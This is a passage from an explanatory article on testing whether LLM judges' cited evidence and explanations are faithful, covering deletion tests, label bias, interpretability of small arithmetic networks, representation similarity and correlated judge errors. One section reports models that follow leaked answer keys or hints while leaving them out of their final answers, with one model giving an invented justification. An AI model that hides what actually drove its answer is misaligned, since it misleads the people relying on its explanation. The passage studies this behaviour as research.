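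The same model disclosed its use of evidence much more often when the researchers had added that evidence. They inserted one misleading article into the prompt for each of 489 questions. The model adopted the article's claims and mentioned the article in 81% of cases, and adopted them without mentioning it in only 2.5%. An inserted article that points to a particular answer is harder to overlook than one of several real ones, so the two experiments don't measure quite the same thing.

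### Rescoring with the other model

Removing the passages a model cited and rescoring the report with the same model shows whether its citations were faithful. To find out whether A and B used the same evidence, the analyst can instead remove the passages that only one model cited and rescore the report with the other. Both models cited passage 8, so it should stay in the text, since removing it could lower both scores and hide the difference between the models. The results in the table are invented.

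| Passages removed | Model A's average score | Model B's average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3, 14 and 21 (cited only by A) | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 11, 19 and 25 (cited only by B) | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Three passages that neither cited | 3.9 | 3.9 |

In this case, B's score depends on passages that only A cited, and very little on those that only B cited. The models cited different passages but used largely the same evidence. If A's score had fallen only in the second row and B's only in the third, the models would also have used different evidence.

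Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, ran a similar test, although not between two LLM judges. They used transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons, scored from 1 to 7 for the quality of the teacher's feedback. Nine LLMs each picked the ten most influential sentences in a transcript. The researchers also trained smaller language models to predict the scores, and used a method called SHAP to estimate how much each sentence contributed to those predictions. They then removed sentences chosen for one type of model and rescored the transcript with the other.

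The sentences the LLMs picked had little effect on the smaller models, but removing just the sentence that SHAP ranked highest often shifted an LLM's score. The lists from SHAP and the LLMs shared only one or two sentences in ten (average Jaccard overlap 0.085). So the LLMs' scores sometimes depended on sentences that SHAP had found for a different model and that the LLMs had mostly not picked.

Even the sentences an LLM picked itself often had little effect on its score. Removing all ten lowered the average score by 0.39 points for the largest Qwen model and by 0.03 for Mistral Small. But rises and falls cancel out in these averages. Removing a sentence in which the teacher handles a mistake badly, for example, should raise the score. Averaging the absolute changes would show whether the sentences mattered so little. The models also gave their sentences and scores in response to separate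 prompts, so the lists are not quite citations for a particular score.

The smaller models' average error was about 0.96 points at best, no better than predicting the same typical score for every transcript, so a sentence that changes their predictions may have little to do with teaching. Using the cross-test on two capable LLM judges is still only a proposal. Kokubu's Toyota documents would be a good place to start, since the four models agreed closely on the scores there but much less on the evidence.

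### When one deletion is not enough

Suppose the report states its 2050 target in both passage 8 and passage 2, and neither model cites passage 2. If a model gives a 4 when the report contains either copy and a 3 when it contains neither, deleting just one of the passages won't change the score, even though the target raises the score by a full point.

In their work on repeated facts in long documents, Yuan and colleagues point out that deleting one passage tests only whether the model needed that passage. Testing whether the answer depended on a fact requires deleting every copy of it.

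In the experiments, models still answered many questions correctly when the official location of the fact was hidden, and failed only once every known copy was hidden too. When the fact had no other copy, hiding the official location was usually enough to make them fail, though GPT-6.1 Sol still answered 33% of those questions correctly.

The analyst therefore has to find all copies of the cited evidence before deleting anything. In tests on three models, hiding the copies found by automated search produced 78% of the extra effect of hiding all known copies. Hiding every occurrence of a key number or phrase reduced correct answers at least as much, but it removed three times as much of the page, so some of that effect may have come from losing other information.

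Another solution is to measure a passage's effect with different combinations of the other passages present. The Shapley value, which SHAP approximates, does this by adding passages one at a time and averaging each passage's contribution over every possible order. Passage 8 raises the score from 3 to 4 if it is added before passage 2 and contributes nothing if it is added after, so both passages have a Shapley value of 0.5. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) uses the same kind of case to show that deleting one item at a time can miss two important ones. An exact calculation for 27 passages would need about 134 million versions of the report, so researchers use a sample.

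*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) points out that deletion may change the output either because information is missing or because the shortened text is unlike what the model normally reads. This matters most for tests of sufficiency, which keep only the cited passages. A company report reduced to four of its 27 passages might score lower just because it looks incomplete.

Rewriting a passage instead of deleting it avoids this problem. The analyst can replace the 2030 target with a sentence of the same length that says the company has set no target for 2030. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with medical conversations. For each of 493 criteria, a model wrote one reply meant to meet the criterion and another meant to violate it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, gave both expected verdicts only 37.7% of the time. Some replies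 may not have worked as intended, since another small model wrote them, and stronger judges would probably do much better. But a judge that gives both replies the same verdict cannot have used the evidence that distinguishes them, whatever its rationale cites.

### Labels that should not matter

A complementary test leaves all the evidence in place and changes something that should be irrelevant. *Faithful or Fabricated?* ran this kind of test on five small judges, each with seven to nine billion parameters. Each judge compared 1,000 pairs of summaries. In the main experiments, the same language model wrote both summaries in a pair as paraphrases of each other. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

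The judges first saw the summaries without labels. In other conditions, the researchers labeled one summary as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older, extractive program. They also swapped the labels or replaced them with uninformative badges. Because the summaries never changed, any consistent change in the verdict or explanation had to come from the labels.

Without labels, each judge chose the first summary between 460 and 550 times out of 1,000. With the original labels, three of the five judges chose the summary labelled as the language model's all 1,000 times, and the other two chose it 860 and 750 times. Although the labels contained no evidence about quality, they made the judges agree with one another far more often. The results for swapped labels are less clear, because in one place the paper describes the judges as ignoring the misleading labels and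 in another as following them.

The researchers studied the explanations separately by looking only at pairs for which a judge gave the same verdict with and without labels. They report that the explanations still differed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite), and conclude that the judges substantially rewrote their reasons.

That figure is hard to accept. The paper defines the distance as (1 − c)/2, where c is the cosine similarity between the two explanations' embeddings. A distance of 0.75 to 0.81 would require a similarity of −0.50 to −0.62, which is very unlikely for two English explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries. The numbers may instead be another measure the paper defines, the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold. Even then, the wording of an explanation can change while the evidence stays the same, as Suzuki's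 tests of medical documents showed.

The researchers also measured whether explanations shifted towards the label. An explanation scored 1 if its embedding was closer to a description of the favoured label, and 0 if it was closer to the opposite one. Mistral-7B averaged about 0.43, Llama-3.1-8B 0.25 to 0.35, and the other three at most 0.10. Explanations with no leaning would average 0.5, so the Mistral and Llama figures do not by themselves support the paper's reading of them as signs of alignment with the labels. Mistral's 0.43 would show influence only if explanations written without labels scored lower. The study is good evidence that irrelevant labels can determine a verdict, but much weaker evidence about how they affect the explanations.

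### Writing the evidence down first

*Faithful or Fabricated?* proposes a remedy called Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the text for each note, without giving a verdict. It then scores each summary using only these notes, which it can no longer change, and the scores determine the winner.

With this procedure, the labels had almost no effect. Whichever labels they saw, the judges declared a tie on 816 to 937 of the 1,000 pairs and split the rest about evenly. The labels had a large effect when the judges were asked to consider the same four criteria without notes fixed in advance. They then declared ties on 71 to 84% of pairs without labels, but on only 8 to 22% with the original labels.

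However, the summaries in each pair were nearly equivalent, so a judge that always answered "tie" would have passed this test perfectly. The experiment therefore cannot show whether Proof-Before-Preference still picks the better summary when there is one.

Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, tested a stricter version on 1,500 pairs of answers for which people had a clear preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 judged each pair in both orders under four procedures, giving 24,000 judgements. In the ordinary procedure, the judge compared the answers and gave a verdict. In the structured one, it also had to list criteria and exact evidence in the same response. In the "evidence lock", the judge recorded the evidence in one call without choosing a winner, then chose a winner from that record in a second call, without seeing the question or the answers. In the fourth procedure,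 it assessed each answer separately before comparing the two records.

| Procedure | Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreement with people | GPT-5, agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.3% | 75.8% |
| Structured | 76.0% | 75.6% |
| Evidence lock | 71.7% | 70.0% |
| Separate assessments | 67.3% | 69.2% |

Asking for evidence did no harm, but the evidence lock, which made the verdict depend on a frozen record, reduced agreement by 4.3 points for Claude (95% interval 2.8 to 5.7) and 5.6 points for GPT-5 (4.2 to 7.0) compared with the structured procedure. The verdicts also depended more on which answer came first. Claude's changed with the order on 18.9% of pairs, up from 10.9% with the ordinary procedure, and GPT-5's on 15.9%, up from 8.3%.

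The most important difference between the two studies is what the judge could see when it scored. In Proof-Before-Preference, the instructions said to use only the notes, but the prompt still contained the document and both summaries, so the judge could notice something its notes had missed. The judge in Singh's second call could not do this. In a secondary analysis, 65% of Claude's explanations under the lock mentioned the criterion that people considered decisive, compared with 73% under the ordinary procedure.

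The studies also measured success differently. *Faithful or Fabricated?* rewarded ties between near-identical summaries. Singh counted a tie as a failure to match people's preference, so if frozen notes make judges more cautious, some of the lost agreement may be extra ties rather than wrong choices. Singh's procedure also changed several things at once, including the number of calls and the judge's access to the answers. A version in which the second call included both the frozen notes and the original answers would show how much of the lost agreement came from hiding the answers.

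The evidence lock has one advantage for an auditor. DeYoung and colleagues consider a system faithful by design if one part selects the evidence and another decides from that selection alone. Singh's second call fits this description because it received information about the answers only through the record. The auditor would still not know which lines of the record mattered, or whether the first call had favoured one answer when choosing what to record. The structured procedure preserves the judge's accuracy but doesn't guarantee that the decision came only from the selected evidence, so the citations still need deletion tests.

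### What the reasoning mentions and the answer leaves out

Many current models write a long stretch of reasoning before the answer users see. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the reasoning with the answer in 12 reasoning models with public weights. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases, a model chose the wrong answer the hint suggested. Young searched the reasoning and the final answer for words connected with the hint.

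| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and final answer | 32.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The share of cases in which only the reasoning mentioned the hint ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Answers usually mentioned the hint when the model had followed the professor, but more often omitted it when the model had used the leaked answer key.

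The 55.4% probably overstates deliberate concealment. Many of the final answers were a single letter, so they couldn't mention anything else. The search also counted ordinary words such as "source" and "pattern", which are more likely to appear by chance in thousands of words of reasoning than in a short answer. An LLM judge told to cite its evidence has to write more, so its rate could be quite different.

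A few longer answers are more relevant to judges. One question asked about diabetes and infections from urinary catheters, and the hint pointed to an option saying that diabetic patients are less likely to have mineral deposits on the catheter. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning supported a different option, but its final answer gave the hinted one and justified it by claiming that diabetes dilutes the urine and so reduces the minerals that form deposits. That argument appears nowhere in the reasoning, yet someone who read only the answer would take it for the evidence behind the choice.

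The 11.8% of cases with no mention of the hint suggest that the written reasoning is also incomplete. Sarfati and colleagues made a larger forecasting model answer without reasoning. On 67% of questions, its answer matched the one it usually gave after reasoning. The written reasoning may have had little influence on many of those answers.

The same method would work for the company report. The analyst could add a line saying an earlier reviewer gave it a 2, and see whether A and B lower their scores. If both do, and they cite different weaknesses in the report without mentioning the reviewer, neither list of citations will include the reason their scores match.

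## What matching outputs show about a model's internal workings

Deleting passages can show which parts of a report a model's score depends on, but not how the model turns those parts into a score. Models A and B could both depend on the 2030 target and still process it differently. The clearest examples of such differences come from small networks trained on arithmetic, because researchers can follow the computation step by step.

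### The clock and the pizza

In modular addition, numbers start again after reaching a fixed limit. On a clock the limit is 12, so four hours after 11 o'clock is 3 o'clock. Nanda and colleagues analyzed a small network trained on such sums and found that it worked much like a clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) later trained similar networks on sums with a limit of 59 and found a second method, which they described in *The Clock and the Pizza*.

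Both methods place every number on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. The clock method adds the angles of the two numbers and reads the answer from the total. Adding the angles requires the network to multiply the coordinates of one point by those of the other, which it can do with its attention weights.

The pizza method takes the midpoint of the two points. On a clock face, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 6 + 10 all come to 4, and the midpoints of all three pairs lie on the line from 2 to 8. Every answer has its own line, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on. This requires absolute values but no multiplication. The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have the same midpoint, although the answers are 8 and 10.

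For each candidate answer c to the sum of a and b, the two methods compute these scores, where w is the angle between one number and the next:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the same for every candidate answer, so it doesn't change which one scores highest. But it shrinks the gap between the highest score and the others when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair that is opposite on one circle is closer together on another.

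Zhong and colleagues compared two networks that both learned the task perfectly, so nobody could have told them apart by their final answers. Model B had ordinary attention weights, while Model A had fixed ones, which cannot multiply. When the researchers isolated each of Model A's circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula 75%. With only one circle left, Model A's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every sum wrong at certain differences between a and b. Model B's accuracy did not depend on that difference.

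Small design choices determined which method a network learned. As the researchers moved from fixed to ordinary attention weights, networks switched sharply from the pizza method to the clock method, and wider networks switched closer to the ordinary end. Only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one general algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. Several whole numbers from 0 to 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. Similarly, each group of neurons in the networks favours a set of candidate answers, and the groups together pick out one.

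In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of trained networks, along with the original clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. Both kinds arranged pairs of numbers in the same disc shape in the first layer after attention. They conclude that the clock, as first described, "does not occur naturally in practice".

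Whether two networks use the same algorithm therefore depends on how detailed the description is. The two later papers make a good case that clocks and pizzas share a general plan. But Models A and B still failed in different ways when they had only one circle, and anyone who describes them as the same has to explain why. Likewise, "both models look for dated targets" could be true of two LLM judges and still leave out a difference that matters on unusual reports.

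### Several explanations for one network

A single network can also have several explanations that fit it equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of a network's workings are identifiable.

They began with a network that has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is true, and accept either.

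The network was small enough to test every circuit, meaning every part that connects the inputs to the output. 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. These circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each as a series of logical steps.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that could be carrying out each algorithm's steps. To test a match, they replaced the activity of some neurons with their activity on a different input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

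The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but not to one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because they include cases where the same algorithm occupies different neurons, which matters less than a difference in algorithm. A circuit that works alone also may not be the one the full network relies on, just as a passage can be enough for a score without being the one a model used. Méloux and colleagues add that several explanations may be acceptable if each predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it. The results still show that an explanation can pass the standard tests without being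 the only correct one.

Different groups of neurons in a language model can also produce the same change in its answer. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave three small models two-step questions, such as a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar and whose intermediate step is Simba. Copying the activity of 12 neurons from a simpler question about the film's main character often changed the answer from Scar to Simba. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 combinations of the 12 neurons. For 17 of the 28 questions where the full group changed the model's preferred answer, two combinations with no neurons in common could each do so alone. An analyst who found only one of them might wrongly conclude that it was the only mechanism.

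Models with equal accuracy can also differ in how many parts they need for a task. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the units that move information between words. They looked for the smallest set of heads that could switch a model's answer at least 90% of the time when given activity from another prompt. Three models from one family recalled countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model needed two heads, while the smaller and larger models each needed three. These numbers depend on the 90% threshold. Models with different numbers of heads could still follow the same general plan, although a circuit diagram of one would be wrong for the others.

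### Sixteen models and 800 problems

Researchers cannot list every possible explanation of a large model, so many compare representations instead. A representation is the list of activation values that a layer produces for an input. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that capable models represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even when they differ in design, training data and type of input. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

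Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested whether models with similar representations also reason similarly. They gave 16 language models 200 problems each in mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. Most of the results concern 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They used two larger models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, as a check.

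Layers in different models have different numbers of neurons, so it is impossible to compare them neuron by neuron. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead asks whether the problems that are similar to each other in one model are also similar in the other:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y contain the two models' activations, with one row per problem, one column per neuron, and each column's average subtracted. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the models arrange the problems identically, apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if the arrangements are unrelated in the sample.

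The researchers first found that representations were more alike on problems that most models got wrong. CKA was 0.897 for problems that at most four of the 14 models solved and 0.830 for those that at least ten solved. Similarity was also higher on the harder problems when measured by each problem's nearest neighbours. However, the result varied greatly by subject.

| Problems | CKA on hard problems minus CKA on easy ones |
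|---|---|
| All four sets together | +0.067 |
| Science | +0.110 |
| Common misconceptions | +0.084 |
| Everyday situations | +0.007 |
| Mathematics | −0.122 |

The four separate gaps average only 0.02. Much of the overall gap may therefore come from combining the sets, since the hard and easy groups probably contain different mixes of subjects. Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics is different because few methods lead to the right answer, but they did not test this.

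They also found that two models' representations were more similar when the models' answers differed (CKA of 0.951) than when they matched (0.906). This is striking, but the two groups contained different numbers of problems, and CKA tends to be higher in small samples.

The second finding is a drop in CKA from 0.875 in earlier layers to 0.274 in later ones, which the paper calls a "generation gap". Despite the name, the researchers took both measurements at the last word fragment of the prompt, before the models had generated anything. The later layers prepare to choose the next word fragment, and models divide text into fragments differently, so part of the drop may be unrelated to reasoning. The paper also gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in another analysis, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

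Third, models share some information that they may not use. Usama and Chang trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from one model's activations whether that model would answer correctly. The probe was right 66% of the time when applied to another model, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome, so the models shared only a little of this information. Removing the part of the activations that the probe relied on changed 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% in a larger test.

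Models may still use other parts of their shared representations. A sign that a question is difficult can predict a wrong answer without helping to produce it, so removing that sign should change very little. The researchers would have to remove the shared information about a problem's content to find out whether models use it.

A control with untrained models is perhaps the most useful result for interpreting similarity scores. These models, which had random weights, had a CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained models. High similarity can therefore come from the models' common architecture, before they have learned anything. The study is good evidence that a high CKA does not establish shared reasoning, but weaker evidence that the models reason differently, because it never compares their reasoning directly.

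### The case for convergence

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that representations converge "overwhelming", but finds no consensus on what they converge towards. The best current support for convergence comes from *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), which first removed a large part of the apparent effect. It points out that CKA, a measure of similarity between representations, rises by chance when layers have many neurons and the sample is small. Reporting the highest value over many pairs of layers raises the score further. Larger models are wider and deeper, so both effects will make them look more alike.

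To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items for one model and measured how much similarity remained. They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching texts. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size.

A different measure counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, much like comparing two lists of cited passages. Chance overlap is only about 1% here, and the measure's correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them.

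Broader convergence is still possible. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that the correction can remove the trend in CKA when applied to the highest value over all layers. At a fixed layer, in the middle or at the end, corrected CKA still rose with the size of the language model. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports agreement on a larger structure, the network of links that connects all the items by the shortest total distance. But Shi and colleagues calculate that about 88% of the links two models share join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this is mostly the same evidence as agreement on nearest neighbours.

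Two models can represent the same inputs as similar and still compute their outputs differently. For example, models A and B could both represent reports with dated targets as similar, while only A's later layers use that similarity to set the score. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) shows mathematically that simple two-layer networks can have similar representations but different functions, or similar functions but different representations. Such mismatches are more limited if a network has to keep working when its weights change slightly.

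A closer match between two models' outputs can also be evidence that their representations are similar, but this depends on how closeness is measured. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models can give nearly the same probabilities, by a standard measure, and still have very different representations. If the probabilities are close under a stricter measure, the representations must be similar up to a linear transformation. Two matching scores of 4 are much weaker evidence of similar representations than either kind of match.

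### When the method causes the disagreement

Feature attribution gives each part of an input a number for its contribution to the output. Different attribution methods often disagree about a single prediction by one model, which complicates using them to compare two models. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) documented these disagreements and found that practitioners had no principled way to resolve them. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the typical rank correlation between methods that people treat as interchangeable was below 0.5.

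Suppose a model gives a report a 4 if it contains both a dated target and an auditor's statement, and a 3 otherwise. One method starts with the full report and removes each item separately. Removing either lowers the score by a point, so each gets a contribution of 1. Another method starts with neither item and adds each separately. Adding either leaves the score at 3, so each gets 0. The Shapley value averages these two effects and gives each item 0.5. All three results are correct because the methods measure different quantities.

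*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that much reported disagreement is of this kind. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) also warns about the choice of baseline, the input that stands for "nothing there". An analyst who compares two models should therefore use the same method, baseline, passages and type of output for both. Many methods also rely on random sampling, so agreement between the models should be compared with agreement between repeated runs on the same model, as with citations.

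### Which findings could transfer

Suppose a researcher has worked out how model A scores company reports, and model B gives the same scores. Usama and Chang expect findings about how models process their input to carry over from one model to another, but not findings about reasoning in later layers. Their guess is reasonable, but they base it on CKA and did not test whether a finding from one model holds in another.

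*Position* (2026), which urges researchers to study how models develop during training, notes that when a circuit is found in one version of GPT-2, researchers usually don't know whether it also exists in a larger version or in a copy trained from a different random start. He et al. examined six GPT-2 models with the same architecture, all at least 98.9% accurate on the same language task. The original GPT-2 needed three attention heads, while the five retrained copies needed two.

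A finding's level of detail affects whether it can transfer to another model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that circuits made of large components recur across examples of a task but also turn up in unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary from example to example. A coarse finding may transfer because it isn't specific to the task, while a detailed one may not hold for every example even in the original model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) finds evidence that a model can handle examples of the same task by different mechanisms, so the researcher should first check that the finding covers all of A's scores.

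Some general findings hold across models. He and colleagues tested whether refusal of harmful requests depends on a single direction in a model's activations, meaning one pattern across many neurons. In each of the five models that usually refused, removing one such direction cut the refusal rate from between 65% and 91% to at most 1.4%. All five had such a direction, but the researchers had to find it separately in each model.

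The same approach would work for company reports. If A's score depends on a group of neurons that carries information about dated targets, the researcher should look for a counterpart in B, then test both groups on new reports, each with one version that includes the target and one that doesn't. For each model, the researcher runs the version with the target but replaces the group's activity with its activity from the other version. This should lower the score about as much as deleting the target from the text. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a way to compare two networks' implementations without first fully interpreting either one.

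The test needs more than random neurons as a control. In another experiment, Yavuz switched off 12 neurons while a small model answered questions about capital cities. The model's preference for the correct answer fell by 27%, and by 24% on ten new questions, while switching off random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activity with their activity on other capital questions changed almost nothing, so there was no sign that they carried information about the particular city. For company reports, the equivalent control is to copy activity from a different report that also has a dated target, which should leave the score about the same.

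The new reports should also include some that separate dated targets from tables of figures, as in the earlier test for correlated features. The sample must be large enough. He and colleagues found that relying on a circuit's success rate over 100 prompts led to false claims 38% of the time when the true rate was half a percentage point below the threshold. With 2,000 prompts, the same method still led to false claims 16% of the time.

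This test requires access to the models' activations. Outside researchers cannot run it on three of the four models in Kokubu's study, because those models are available only through their companies' services. Researchers can still edit the reports and compare how the scores change, which would show whether the models respond to the same evidence but not whether they process it in the same way.

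## When agreement for different reasons should raise or lower trust

When two models give a company report a score of 4 but cite different passages, some readers may see two separate lines of support for the score. Others may put the agreement down to luck, reasoning that the models responded to different things that happened to occur together in this report and that their scores will diverge on the next unusual one.

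Whether agreement for different reasons should raise or lower trust depends largely on whether the two models tend to make the same mistakes. Readers can learn little about that from one report and its two lists of citations.

### Two models that both say yes

Suppose models A and B are asked whether a company has a credible plan to cut its emissions. Before anyone reads the report, yes and no are equally likely. Each model is right 80% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no, and both say yes.

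If their errors are independent, both answers will be yes with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 when the plan is credible and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 when it isn't, so the odds that the plan is credible are 16 to 1. If they make all the same errors, B always gives the same answer as A, so the odds are 4 to 1, the same as for A alone.

An analyst who thinks these two possibilities equally likely might expect odds of about 10 to 1, halfway between. The correct figure is 6 to 1:

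(0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.72 / 0.12 = 6

Shared errors account for 0.10 of the 0.12 in the denominator, so they cause most of the cases in which both models are wrong. Agreement itself also slightly raises the chance that the models' errors are shared, from 50% to about 60% once both have said yes.

Different citations should lower the chance that two models share errors, but perhaps not by much. If models with independent errors cite mostly different passages 60% of the time, and models with shared errors do so 40% of the time, seeing different citations raises the odds that the agreed score is right only from 6 to 1 to about 6.8 to 1. An analyst who became 75% sure that the errors were independent would still get odds of only 8.5 to 1. Two models can also both react to a report's confident tone and then pick different passages to justify their scores.

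The sceptic's worry about new cases is a separate problem, because the 80% accuracy applies only to reports like those used to measure it. Suppose A and B rely on different features, and each is right only 60% of the time on reports from small companies. Two independent yeses then favour yes by only 2.25 to 1. But the models will disagree on 48% of these reports, up from 32%, which should alert the analyst. If both models relied on the same bad feature, they would make the same errors, and the analyst would see no rise in disagreement.

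Adding more models helps less than it seems to. If ten models like A and B all say yes and their errors are certain to be independent, the odds that yes is correct exceed a million to one. With just a 1% chance that the errors are wholly shared, the odds fall to 57 to 1. With only five models and the same 1% chance, the odds would be higher, about 143 to 1. This is because ten models that are each wrong a fifth of the time would seldom all agree if their errors were independent, so their unanimity is some evidence that the errors are shared. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) describes the same effect in archaeology, legal evidence and cryptography, where a small chance of systemic failure can make certainty fall as the evidence appears to grow.

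### The variety-of-evidence thesis

In philosophy of science, the variety-of-evidence thesis holds that, other things being equal, more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly. Hartmann and Bovens (2001), in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, apply this to measurement, where it implies that positive results from several independent instruments should count for more than positive results from one.

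Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, distinguish two easily confused kinds of variety. Two sources have independent reliability if the reasons one might be wrong don't apply to the other. They test different aspects if they report on different consequences of the hypothesis. Models that cite different passages clearly offer variety of aspects, but their citations don't show whether their reliability is independent.

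In Claveau and Grenier's model, fully independent reliability always gives stronger support than fully shared reliability, but variety of aspects sometimes weakens the support.

One of their examples can easily be adapted to company reports. In this version, a company has a 50% chance of being seriously committed to cutting emissions. Committed companies show a certain sign, such as an outside audit, 33% of the time, and other companies show it 1% of the time. The source that looks for the sign has a 75% chance of being reliable. An unreliable source ignores the facts, and about a third of unreliable sources always say yes. One positive report raises the chance of commitment from 50% to 79%. If the same source then reports a second, equally rare sign, the chance falls to 67%, because even committed companies seldom show both signs, so it becomes more likely that the source always says yes.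 If the source had repeated its report of the first sign instead, the chance would have stayed at 79%.

A lenient LLM judge could create this problem by finding several unusual strengths in an ordinary report. Two models that are lenient in the same way could also create it by each praising something different.

These reversals occur in 28% of the possible settings in Claveau and Grenier's model when sources share their reliability, and in 18% when they don't. Those percentages treat every setting as equally likely, so they don't estimate how often the thesis fails in practice. In *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, Osimani and Landes allow reliable sources to make random errors and biased ones to sometimes give negative reports. In their model, the thesis fails in a considerably smaller share of settings and holds in most realistic cases.

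The reasons for failure also depend on how unreliable sources behave. As Osimani and Landes explain in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, Bovens and Hartmann assume that an unreliable instrument answers at random, so two matching results from one instrument are a sign that it works. This argument applies poorly to language models because they can repeat the same mistake many times.

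### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had LLM judges choose the better of two replies and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91 to 93% of 400 pairs, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. They made the same errors 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Using models from different companies didn't reduce the correlation much. Among six frontier judges, errors correlated at 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among three models from Google.

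These correlations can go straight into the odds. For two judges with accuracy p and error correlation ρ, if yes and no are equally likely and each judge is equally accurate on both, agreement gives odds of

[p² + ρp(1 − p)] / [(1 − p)² + ρp(1 − p)]

If a judge is 92% accurate, the odds that its verdict is right are 11.5 to 1. If two such judges agree, the odds rise to about 132 to 1 when their errors are independent, but only to about 19 to 1 when their errors have a correlation of 0.56. The second verdict still adds evidence, but much less than a reader who assumed independence would think.

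Agreement with a weaker model isn't necessarily stronger evidence just because that model's errors are more independent. Errors of frontier judges correlated at only 0.07 with those of small open models, but the small models were right just 66% of the time. By the same reasoning, when a typical frontier judge and a small model agree, the odds that they are right are about 12 or 13 to 1, compared with about 15 to 1 for two typical frontier judges.

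Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gives the cost of correlation for a whole panel. The formula for the effective number of independent votes is

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Kohli tested nine judges, mostly older models such as GPT-4o, on 1,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. The judges' average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine amounted to about 2.2 independent judges. The equivalent figure for human annotators was 5.8. The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and matched the human majority on 90.9% of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have matched it on 99.99%.

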